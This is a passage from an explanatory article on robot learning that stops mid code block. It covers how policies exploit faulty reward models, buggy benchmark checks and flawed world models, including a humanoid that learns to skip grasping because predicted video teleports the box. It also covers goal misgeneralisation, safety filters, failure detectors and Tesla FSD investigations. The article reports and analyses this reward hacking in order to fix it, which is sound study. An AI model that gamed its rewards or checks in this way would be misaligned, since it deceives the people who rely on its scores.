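where $r$ is the reward for that outcome and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to successes and 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. With $1/\beta=2$, a value picked here to match the size of the measured change, the three old shares grow by factors of about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. After rescaling to 100%, successes make up 30% of attempts and wrong drawers 23%. The measured figures after training were 27% and 25%.

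Both outcomes become more common because both score above the average, and they replace attempts that achieved little. This can happen even if Robometer doesn't score the wrong drawer above the right one. Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before training. Engineers label a few hundred attempts by the starting policy and see whether the harmful ones score above the attempts they could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training.

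They fixed the reward by having a program return every object that the instruction did not name to its original place in the simulator after each attempt. The program then made new images of the scene for Robometer to score, so an upper drawer left open by mistake earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points.

The team also ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before practice to 24.2% after practice with Robometer, but only to 10.8% after practice with the repaired reward. The repair requires a simulator because it involves rewinding the drawer in the middle of a video, which isn't possible with a real drawer.

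Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models produced more successful robots, and they regard accuracy on their test as a good guide to usefulness. Yet in the drawer task, their best model, RoboReward 8B, raised success by only 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. A reward model's average accuracy helps predict how often a robot will succeed, but not which failures will become more common.

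### The shoe that pointed the wrong way

Hand-written checks can be wrong too. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven simulated benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare robot policies, and found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations. The audit began after some methods that speed up a policy by approximating its calculations unexpectedly scored higher than the original policy.

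In one task, the robot's instruction was to pick up a shoe and place it on a mat. The instruction didn't specify which way the toe should point, but the program that generated the demonstrations always placed the shoe with its toe pointing left, and the success check required this too. In one pair of attempts from the same starting position, the original policy placed the shoe on the mat pointing right and failed the check, while the faster version placed it pointing left and passed.

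Chen and colleagues removed the requirement about the toe and kept the one about the mat. The original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74% and the faster version's from 68% to 69%, so the original policy now scored higher. The original check had rejected correct placements in about one in eleven of that policy's attempts. A robot that practised with that check as its reward would have raised its score by learning to turn shoes to the left.

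The check's code worked as written, but it didn't match the instruction, so the team could also have fixed the error by adding the toe to the instruction. They did change the instruction for a task about ordering blocks by size.

Nine of the 22 bugs were mismatches between instructions, demonstrations and checks. The others concerned how the tests started or whether anyone could repeat them, but some of these also led to wrong verdicts. In one kitchen task, the same counter could be both the starting place and the destination, so the robot could pass without moving. After the repair, the success rate fell from 20% to 0%. In another benchmark, a robot was told to turn a stove on, but the check required it to be off.

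The design limitations are cases in which the code works as intended but measures too little. In a task where the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin, one policy knocked the bottle off the table, and it rolled into the bin. The check tested only where the bottle ended up, so it recorded a success. Chen and colleagues then required the gripper to have been above the bin in the quarter of a second before the bottle entered. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while that of one of the faster versions fell from 28% to 22%.

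Another flaw was a simulated hammer's unrealistic weight of 1 gram. When the team changed this to 600 grams, the original policy's success rate fell from 79% to 27%. The team looked first at tasks with suspicious results, so the audit doesn't show how common such flaws are in robot tests generally. But researchers had used these benchmarks to compare policies without noticing the flaws.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

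A robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the packing robot practises at a table where the phone always lies to the left of a power bank of similar size, and it correctly receives one point whenever the phone ends up in the box. Packing the phone and packing the object on the left then earn the same score in every attempt, so the reward gives no basis for favouring either goal. If the power bank is on the left in a new tray, the robot may pack it quickly and neatly instead of the phone.

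This is goal misgeneralisation: the robot keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for a goal that only happened to coincide with the right one during training. Unlike the flipped brick, this can happen even with a perfect reward. Ten thousand more attempts at the same table would not prevent it either. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since many rewards fit the same recordings, but here the uncertain goal is hidden inside the policy and not written down.

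The second task in *CriticHack* shows how this could arise. A simulated arm had to choose a bright red cube over a decoy cube beside it and stack it on a block. The starting policy chose by position, so when the cubes were swapped, it largely switched to stacking the other one. Robometer also gave higher scores for taking a cube from the second position, regardless of which cube was there. Practice eliminated wrong stacks and raised success above 80% when the red cube was in that position, but raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when a nearly identical decoy was there instead.

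The second result came from a reward error, since the wrong stacks disappeared after practice with a correct reward. The first result is more worrying for goal misgeneralisation, because the policy may be choosing cubes by position even though its success rate looks excellent. An engineer could test this by swapping the cubes. Moving the cubes at random during training would make position useless for choosing between them.

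Goal misgeneralisation is usually a learned fault by the rough test, because the remedy is more varied data. In simulation, though, a single setting that a person chose may control whether the cubes change places.

### Harms that leave no mark on the score

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a clean success from a lucky one. Suppose the packing robot saves 20 steps by sliding the phone along the edge of the box instead of lifting it clear. If the phone looks fine at the end, the attempt counts as a success and the slide gets an advantage of about +20, so practice will teach the robot to slide. Suppose also that one slide in 200 leaves a hairline crack that a customer finds a month later. A day of 9,834 attempts, as in the fleet study, would then produce about 49 cracked phones, all recorded as successes.

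The score also misses near misses. A gripper that passes 1 cm from someone's fingers gets the same score as one that passes a metre away, and the score changes only if the gripper hits somebody. In one benchmark task in the audit, the robot had to take a drink out of a fridge, and the attempt still counted as a success if it dropped the carton on the way out. When success required a controlled removal, one policy's success rate fell from 19% to 9%.

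Rough movement harms a robot more slowly, by wearing out its joints and gears. Chen and colleagues measured jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes, in a task that required both arms to pick up bottles. In simulation, the original policy succeeded 49% of the time, and two faster versions succeeded 46% and 50% of the time. The faster versions also moved slightly more smoothly. On the real robot, however, their average jerk was 1.35 and 1.43 times the original policy's, an increase that could not have been predicted from the success rates or the simulated motion.

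Even the correct reward in the drawer experiment ignored side effects. Some attempts that opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one counted as full successes. Luo and colleagues tried cancelling the reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction had not named. This failed because good attempts often nudged a neighbouring drawer slightly and lost their reward too. To make such a rule work, an engineer has to decide how many millimetres of movement are acceptable, and that setting can also be wrong.

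## Can a robot make its mistakes without hurting anyone?

A robot that learns by practice has to fail, but some failures, such as a gripper closing on someone's hand, must not happen even once. Engineers can have the robot practice in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. They can also limit what the robot may do, or watch for signs of trouble and stop it.

### Practice in a physics simulator

A physics simulator calculates how objects move from written rules and from numbers for mass, friction and shape. Dropping a simulated phone costs nothing, but some of the numbers are always slightly wrong. Suppose two fingers hold a 200-gram phone by its sides. Each finger must press with a force of at least

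$$N=\frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $m$ is the phone's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If $\mu$ is 0.6 in the simulator, 1.6 newtons is enough, so a policy could learn to press with 2. If the real phone has a slicker case with $\mu=0.4$, the fingers need about 2.5 newtons, and the robot drops it.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the program changes such numbers between attempts. If $\mu$ varies between 0.3 and 0.9, only a policy that presses with at least 3.3 newtons succeeds every time, and that policy can also hold the slick phone. It still drops a wet phone with $\mu=0.2$, which needs 4.9 newtons. Randomisation covers only the quantities that engineers thought to vary, within the ranges they chose.

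Reinforcement learning can also exploit a simulator's errors, just as it exploits a faulty reward. A robot that practised with the 1-gram hammer from the benchmark audit could learn to flick it about in ways that are impossible with a real hammer. It could also learn to exploit bugs in the simulator's code.

### Rebuilding a failure twenty times

A robot can also fail once in the real world and do the rest of its learning in simulation. In *Fail2Progress*, Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) worked with robots that plan a series of skills, such as pushing an object or picking it up and placing it. A neural network predicts the result of each skill as a set of relations between objects, for example that a cup will be inside a box. If the cameras then show the cup outside the box, the robot records a failure.

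After a failure, a program rebuilds the scene in a simulator from simple shapes and repeats the action. If the simulated cup also ends up outside the box, the simulator was right and the network's prediction was wrong, so simulated practice can help. If the cup lands in the box, the simulator is wrong about this situation, and the method can't correct the failure.

In the first case, the program creates 20 variations of the scene, choosing actions for which the network's predictions are least certain, and retrains the network on them. In simulated tests of tidying a table, this raised the success rate from 11% to 86%. Adding 2,000 examples that did not focus on the failure gave only 16%, and having the robot replan after a failure gave 24%.

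The method succeeded around 80% of the time on a real robot, with ten trials for each number of objects. The success rate fell when Huang and colleagues added noise to the robot's 3D measurements, because the rebuilt scenes no longer matched the real ones. The method also assumes that the first failure is harmless enough to happen once.

### Practice in predicted video

Building a simulator takes a lot of work, and soft objects such as cloth are hard to simulate. A world model avoids much of this work. In robot learning, the term usually means a neural network that takes the current camera images and a planned movement and predicts what the cameras will see next. It learns to do this from recordings, so nobody has to enter physical properties such as the friction of a phone case.

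Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, used a world model to improve a policy based on π0.5. The policy proposes a short run of $H$ movements, one network predicts the resulting images, and another estimates how close each image is to a finished task. The advantage of the run is

$$A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}V(\hat o_{t+k})-V(o_t),$$

where $V$ is the estimated progress, $o_t$ is the current set of images and $\hat o_{t+k}$ is a predicted one. If progress is 0.40 now and averages 0.48 over the predicted images, the advantage is +0.08. The policy then learns from the movement and its advantage, much as in RECAP. The program predicts at most two runs in a row from any recorded image, because errors in predicted video accumulate.

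The resulting policy, tested on a real two-armed robot, sorted bricks from a moving conveyor belt in 85% of attempts, packed a backpack in 85% and closed a box in 95%. Yang and colleagues' own version of RECAP, built on the same starting policy and recordings, succeeded in 50%, 40% and 60%. The differences are large, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each comes from about 20 trials.

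The robot still made some real mistakes, and training continued to use recordings of its failed attempts and of human corrections alongside the predicted video. In a brick-sorting test, the success rate was 50% when recorded data made up 60% of the training mixture, but 5% when it made up 10%. The method also needs a lot of computing. The image-predicting network trained for about seven days on 16 H100 processors, then for about three more days on eight to adapt to the tasks.

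*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared practice in a world model with practice in a physics simulator. The policy practised whole attempts of up to 40 steps in video predicted by the world model, and GPT-4o judged from the video whether each attempt had succeeded. The table shows success rates on real robots, mostly from five groups of ten trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice in simulator | Practice in world model |
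|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The world model did better on three of the four tasks, even though the simulator had copies of the test set-ups and the world-model training did not include these tasks. But the rewards also differed. In the simulator, the robot rarely finished a task at first, so the team gave it points for partial progress instead of scoring each attempt as a success or failure. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the predicted video.

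The team also trained a policy in the world model from a single image of the real drawer the robot was about to close. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally got worse.

### The box that teleported

Robots can also exploit mistakes in a world model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that practised grasping a box by its handle and lifting it. In the predicted video, the box would jump into the robot's hand when the hand moved into a lifting position, even if it hadn't grasped anything. The policy learned to skip the grasp because it still received the reward.

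One cause is a lack of failures in the training data. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, replayed 50 real interactions inside a world model trained on expert recordings of the tasks. The real robot had failed in 20 of them, but the model predicted success in 11 of those 20. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, the model wrongly predicted success in only one. However, it also wrongly predicted failure in 4 of the 30 real successes, up from 2.

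*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a world model ranking one policy above another when the order is reversed in reality. For example, suppose a careful grasp works 90% of the time in both the model and reality, while a near miss always works in the model and never in reality. Training in the model will choose the near miss. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a weaker definition of exploitation, it derives a planning length within which exploitation can be prevented. This gives some theoretical support for keeping predictions short, as *RISE* does.

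Searching for better movements won't correct a world model that mistakes a near miss for a grasp. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes this error in a simulated task, where the model predicted that a cube would "magically" attach to an arm that had missed it. Retraining the world model on the policy's failed attempts raised success on the harder version of the task from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to score how unreliable each predicted video is, so that bad predictions influence the policy less.

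The humanoid's engineers corrected their model by running the policy that had exploited it on the real robot and recording the results. Guo and colleagues also needed 50 real attempts at each of five kinds of task in each of two rounds. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, of which 11.6 came from the imagined attempts. World models can considerably reduce the number of real mistakes, but engineers still need some to find out where the model is wrong. Collecting them is acceptable when the robot might drop a box, but not when it might crush someone's hand.

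### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from the reward. Engineers define a cost, such as one point for every attempt in which the robot hits somebody, and set a limit on its average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le c.$$

A common solution is to train on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The program raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. Engineers then choose an acceptable rate of harm and the program finds the penalty, whereas in RECAP they had to guess how large the penalty for failure should be.

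With this method, the robot can still hurt someone while it practices. The program starts with an untrained or partly trained policy and raises $\lambda$ only after it has recorded collisions. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy that meets a limit of one collision in 1,000 attempts may still hit someone on its next attempt. Checking the limit takes a long time, too. A policy with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of causing no collisions in 3,000 attempts. Constrained learning is therefore better suited to simulators, or to harms that people can tolerate occasionally, such as scratches on a box.

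### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes it if it is dangerous. Suppose an arm moves along a straight line towards a person who is standing still. Let $d$ be the distance between them, $d_0$ the smallest distance allowed and $v$ the arm's speed towards the person. The filter applies the rule

$$v\le a(d-d_0).$$

With $a=2$ per second, $d=0.5$ m and $d_0=0.2$ m, the limit is $2\times(0.5-0.2)=0.6$ m/s. The filter leaves a command of 0.4 m/s from the policy unchanged but reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s. At a distance of 0.3 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.2 m it is zero, so the arm may not move any closer.

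To see why the rule works, let $h=d-d_0$ be the remaining margin. The margin shrinks at speed $v$, so the rule means that

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -ah,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-at}.$$

The right-hand side keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If the arm always moves as fast as the rule allows, a margin of 30 cm shrinks to about 4 cm after one second and 5 mm after two. Engineers call a function such as $h$ a control barrier function. For a whole arm, the filter searches the commands that keep every margin within its limit for the one closest to the policy's command.

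The calculation assumes that the distance is correct, that the arm can change speed immediately, and that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the arm at 1 m/s, the closing speed must still not exceed 0.6 m/s, so the arm has to back away at at least 0.4 m/s. A filter that ignores the person's speed would let the arm keep moving towards them.

A unit error can disable the filter completely. Suppose a new sensor reports 500, meaning millimetres, and the filter reads this as 500 metres. The limit becomes $2\times(500-0.2)=999.6$ m/s, so the filter never changes a command. The bug is silent because the robot works normally until someone gets in its way. If an engineer instead enters $d_0$ as 20, meaning centimetres, in a filter that expects metres, the limit at a distance of 0.5 m becomes −39 m/s. The arm would try to back away from everything, and the engineers would notice at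 once.

Failing to detect a person has the same effect as the unit error. If the camera software misses someone half a metre away and instead measures the distance to a wall 3 metres away, the speed limit is 5.6 m/s, even though the filter's code and arithmetic are correct. If a neural network was supposed to recognise the person, this is a learned fault in a part of the robot that people may think of as hand-written.

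### How well do filters work on learned robots?

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a filter of this kind to π0.5 without retraining it. The filter calculates the margins from sensor data while the robot works. It covers anything the gripper is holding as well as the whole arm, because a long spoon in the gripper can get too close to someone's face even when the arm stays clear.

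On a set of simulated tasks called SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter than without it. The team then ran the filter on a real arm while obstacles moved and people interfered. But about one simulated attempt in eleven still ended in a collision, so the mathematical guarantee evidently did not hold in every attempt.

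A filter must also distinguish obstacles from objects the robot is allowed to touch, because a packing robot that kept 20 cm away from everything could never pick up a phone. Some filters use a vision-language model to identify the obstacles, but *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that this takes too long to repeat while the robot moves. These filters therefore identify obstacles only at the start and can't track one that moves.

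The paper's alternative uses signals inside the policy's network that show which object the robot is about to approach. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle and tracks those objects as they move. This is fast and needs no extra training, but the filter relies on the policy it is supposed to check. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 often reaches for the wrong object when the instruction changes. If the robot wrongly reaches for a glass, this filter would treat the glass as the one object the robot may touch.

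### Detecting trouble

A failure detector continuously estimates whether an attempt is going wrong, so the robot can stop or ask for help. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models. It feeds values from inside the model to a much smaller network, which produces a failure score. The small network learned from successful and failed attempts and adds less than a millisecond to each calculation.

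The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that changes over the course of the attempt. A program sets the threshold using the scores of past successes. For a target of 10% false alarms, it chooses a threshold that about 90% of those successes stay below throughout. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees the false-alarm rate if new attempts resemble the old ones, but not that the detector will catch any failures.

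New tasks often do not meet the condition. When the team set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, the false-alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

In the real-robot tests, an arm performed 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures recorded for each. The detector's training excluded three of the tasks. On new tasks like these, the detector scored a failure higher than a success at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In simulation, the average for new tasks was 78%.

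An engineer can move the threshold to get fewer false alarms but more misses, or the reverse. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with a figure of 64% that stops 10% of good attempts would then catch only about 22% of failures. To catch 80% of failures, it would have to stop about 63% of good attempts. A detector at 78%, the simulated average, would still miss more than half of the failures if it stopped 10% of good attempts.

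In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make such detectors more reliable in unfamiliar conditions by adding attempts with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and to set its threshold. They measured the results with F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both misses and false alarms. F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 on a real robot running π0, an older model from the makers of π0.5, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another version of the model.

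An alarm that was always on would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 on the same tests, because more than half of the test attempts failed. It would be useless in a factory, since the robot would never finish anything. Yet with π0, the improved detector scored lower than this alarm on average across the thresholds tested.

Detectors like these can save time by stopping a robot that has frozen or lost its grip, but they are much less suitable for protecting people. In one of *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm came after an object had slipped out of the gripper. The robot could still pick it up again, but if the object had been a pan of hot oil, the alarm would have come too late to prevent a spill.

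### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely, although if someone's finger is in the gripper, holding still keeps the finger trapped. But a walking robot needs power and constant small movements to stay upright, so it falls if its motors switch off in the middle of a step.

A pole balanced on its end gives a rough idea of how fast. If its weight is at height $z$ and starts a small distance $x_0$ to one side of the point of support, the distance grows approximately as

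$$x(t)=x_0\cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/z}\right).$$

If a humanoid stops balancing with its weight 1 metre up and 2 cm off-centre, the weight will be half a metre off-centre after about 1.2 seconds. A person standing next to a heavy humanoid would have little time to move away. A safer response is for the robot to take another step, slow down and crouch, but this requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If that software is a learned policy, the safe stop depends on the same kind of software it was meant to guard against.

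Safety standards for industrial robots were originally written for machines that can stop where they are. The main international standard, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. It requires protective functions such as an emergency stop, and it sets reliability levels for the parts of the control system that perform them. A robot with a good average success rate at packing phones therefore still needs a reliable stop function. A separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, ISO 25785-1, was still a draft in 2025.

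### Is a hand-written safety layer still necessary?

The main argument for a separate safety layer is that it is independent of the policy. An engineer can check a rule such as $v\le a(d-d_0)$ by hand, which nobody can do with a large neural network, and the rule stays the same when the policy changes after a day of practice. The collision figures for π0.5 also suggest that a policy can learn to do its job well without learning to avoid obstacles. Sharma and colleagues, who are optimistic about training in world models, want rigorous safety checks before anyone uses the resulting policies where safety is critical.

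The argument against relying on such a layer is that its rules are too crude for a home. A robot that must stay 20 cm away from people can't hand someone a cup or help them put on a coat. If engineers allow contact, the rule has to distinguish helpful touches from harmful ones, and the difference depends on the person, the part of the body and what the robot is holding. A distance rule also doesn't stop a robot from leaving a hot pan within a child's reach. Writing a rule for each situation would bring back the long lists of special cases that learning was supposed to replace.

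Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different harms. Learned judgement is probably necessary for the pan and the coat, while hard limits on speed and force can protect people even when the cameras miss them. A moving arm has energy $\tfrac12mv^2$, so if 5 kg of it moves at 2 m/s, it carries 10 joules. A fixed limit of 0.6 m/s reduces this to 0.9 joules without having to detect a person, but it also slows the robot when nobody is near. The limit also offers little protection if the gripper is holding a knife.

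## How much hand-written programming can learning replace?

Engineers who train a network don't have to write the very long program that rules for every hot pan and every coat would require. The claim that learning removes programming errors rests on the idea that engineers can't make mistakes in rules they don't write.

### Why rules run out

Suppose the packing robot's engineers list 20 yes-or-no conditions for a tray, such as whether the phone is face down or the cable hangs over the edge of the box. These combine into $2^{20}$ situations, just over a million. The engineers can't write a branch for each, so they write one rule per condition and rely on the rules working together.

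Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and any pair may conflict. For example, one rule makes the arm push harder when the phone sticks, while another makes it back off when the force reaches 15 newtons. Each rule is sensible, but together they make the arm push and retreat repeatedly until someone switches it off. An engineer can add a rule that limits the number of tries, but that rule may conflict with any of the other twenty.

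A learned policy outputs movements without checking a list of conditions. For a combination that nobody recorded, it outputs a movement similar to those it learned for similar scenes, which is often good enough. But a cloned policy has no equivalent of the line that a hand-written program can include to stop the robot when no rule applies. The packing robot's policy outputs its 14 numbers whether the cameras show a phone or an empty room. Learning therefore replaces gaps and conflicts between rules with guesses, which are learned faults when they are wrong.

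### Software 2.0

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave this idea its best-known name in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". He used "Software 1.0" for the explicit instructions a programmer writes and "Software 2.0" for the weights, or adjustable values, of a neural network. According to Boykis's summary of the essay in *Data ex machina* (2017), engineers specify what the program should do, for instance with examples of inputs and outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits. Karpathy also recognised a drawback, which is that the weights are a "human unfriendly language", according to Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), notes on one of his lectures.

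In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk, Karpathy recalled that as the neural network in Tesla's driver-assistance system grew, his team deleted C++ code that the network could replace. This included code that combined information from different cameras and different moments.

Tesla made the boldest claim about replacing hand-written code with learning in 2024, in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. The notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, announced a single network "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". If one line in a thousand contained a mistake, that would have removed about 300 mistakes.

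The claim covered only driving on city streets. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla kept using hand-written commands for other driving until the end of September 2024. For months, the same car could therefore run two designs, depending on the road. Tesla's figure counts only deleted lines, not the code that remained around the network or any code that engineers wrote to select video clips and train on them.

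### Red lights in Maryland

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, for a system fitted to about 2.9 million cars. Most reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, the car had run a red light, in some cases after stopping completely.

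These reports can't show whether the network drives better or worse than the code it replaced. Many are unproven complaints, the investigation covers every version of FSD, and the regulator gave no violation rate per mile for either design. But the behaviour they concern is easy to specify, since one line of code can keep the car stopped once the software knows that a light is red.

Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but did not say how. Tesla could have corrected a map, written a special rule or trained the network on more recordings of that intersection. By the rough test for programming errors, the first two fixes would point to a programming error and the third to a learned fault, so nobody outside Tesla can tell which kind of failure this was.

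In December 2025, when NHTSA had 62 complaints, it asked Tesla for the causes of the violations (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*). For each crash, it requested a timeline that began 30 seconds before the first violation and showed what the system perceived, what it planned to do, and whether its perception conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asked how FSD resolves such conflicts, so it evidently saw the map as a possible cause, even in a car driven by a neural network.

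In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into glare, dust and other conditions that blind the cameras. Tesla's "degradation detection" system is meant to recognise these conditions so that FSD can warn the driver. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Just Auto reports nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's own analysis found that an update linked to the detection system might have affected three of the nine if the cars had received it in time. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for more information in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

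In October 2026, the regulator also began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) reports that the evidence is three videos and four incidents, none known to involve a crash, and that the regulator has not yet opened a formal investigation. If the complaint is right, one line of code could prevent this fault too, provided the software knows the car is in an active school zone. A network that learned from people may have copied how fast they drive past schools, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

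### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Many technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expect large amounts of data to make humanoids widely useful within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it will take much longer. Goldberg (2025) compared the data used to train robots and chatbots in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of demonstrations he knew of from people steering robots held about one year of data and took nearly a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

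He doubts that other sources can fill the gap soon. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but a contact error of less than a millimetre can make a robot hand drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet extract precise finger movements from it. The remaining source is robots that already do useful work, and companies will only use robots that are reliable now.

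Goldberg therefore wants to combine learning with conventional engineering, which divides a robot's software into modules. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately, and methods based on geometry and physics often come with guarantees. The working robots then collect data for later learning. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which uses this approach. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. Each machine still drops a few packages an hour. If the 22 years are running time, each machine sorts about 520 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%.

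Goldberg's timescale already looks too long. In 2026, Xiaomi announced a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, or about 11 years. Even if collection started at one year of data per year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years after 17 years. Robots may also need much less data than chatbots, since many of their models start from networks already trained on text and images. The fleet of 96 robots needed far less than 100,000 years of practice, but it learned only five tasks, and Goldberg is asking when one robot will be able to do nearly everything.

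He agrees with Richard Sutton that learning from data will eventually overtake conventional engineering, but his argument is about the next few years. It is a strong argument for a company that has to ship parcels this year. There are two reasons for some caution. He has a stake in Ambi, and his only evidence about Waymo, the driverless taxi company, is that he has been told it uses a similar combination.

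### Rules that a program finds by itself

Conventional engineers have to write the rules that connect the modules. Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SymSkill*, built a system at the University of Pennsylvania that learns such rules from demonstrations but keeps them readable. A program first divides the recordings wherever an object starts or stops moving. It then learns where objects usually end up relative to each other, which gives it facts such as "lid on pan" or "banana on plate". For each action, it collects the facts that were true beforehand in every recording:

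$$\text{conditions}=s^{(1)}\cap s^{(2)}\cap\dots\cap s^{(n)},$$

where $s^{(i)}$ is the set of facts that were true just before the action in recording $i$. When someone sets a goal, a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose conditions hold at each step. The robot checks those conditions while it moves and makes a new plan if one fails. The movements themselves are also learned, in a mathematical form that guarantees that they settle at their target.

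The system learned from five minutes of a person moving kitchen objects that it had to take the lid off a pan and put it on the dish rack before taking food out. It also learned the false rule that it could pick up an object from a red plate only if the object was also on a white plate, because the program had registered the object as being on both plates in every recording.

The formula shows how such mistakes arise. Suppose the charging cable happens to lie left of the phone in 90% of recordings. The chance of this happening in all five of five recordings is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the robot will probably treat the cable's position as a condition for picking up the phone. With 50 recordings, the chance falls to 0.5%. The network that braked when the dashboard light came on had the same kind of fault, but here an engineer can read the false condition and delete it.

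Shao and colleagues tested 12 short kitchen tasks in simulation, with five to ten demonstrations for each. The robot succeeded in 85% of attempts, and in 65% when they switched off the checks and replanning. When they replaced the learned movements with a diffusion policy, it succeeded in 3.3%, which mainly shows that diffusion policies need more data. Each task had only ten trials, with reduced variation, and the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts to move things from the counter to the stove. A real robot arm carried out tasks of up to 12 steps, but the paper gives no success rate for them.

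The design also brings back some weaknesses of rules. None of the rules in the paper covers picking up a lid from the table, so a robot that found one there would probably have no plan. The real robot also relied on a motion-capture system to locate everything.

### What an engineer can inspect and repair

| Design | What an engineer can read | How an engineer repairs a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | Every rule | Edits the rule |
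| Explicit plan with learned movements | The plan and the conditions for each step | Edits a condition, or records more examples of one step |
| Single network | Inputs, outputs and any extra signals the network was trained to produce | Changes the data or the training and retrains |

Suppose the packing robot puts the charging adapter in crooked. If the robot is modular, an engineer might see in the log that the camera software measured the adapter's angle as 12 degrees when it was really 20, and know which module to fix. If the robot runs on a single network, it may never compute an angle that the engineer could check.

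Modules also have drawbacks. If each of five modules in a chain is right 98% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time. Each module also passes on only the information its designers thought to include. If the camera software reports only an object's position and angle, the planner can't react to a torn bag. A single network can use anything in the image, which is the best technical argument for Tesla's design.

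### When an AI system writes the program

Engineers can also keep the readable program but have a language model write it. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google gave a model an instruction, some worked examples and a list of functions for finding objects and moving the arm. The model then wrote a short program that called those functions. In newer systems, the model also revises the program after a failure. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RoboRSI, as writing and repairing the code for a robot's skills.

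An invented example shows how such a loop could work on the packing robot. The model writes a program that finds the phone, grips it, moves it over the box, lowers it 8 cm and lets go. On the first run, the phone lies face down, so the function for finding it returns nothing and the program crashes. The model reads the error message and adds a step that also searches for the back of the phone.

On the second run nothing crashes, but the phone jams on the edge of the box. The model now has to work out the cause from the camera images and the force readings. It adds a few lines:

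```
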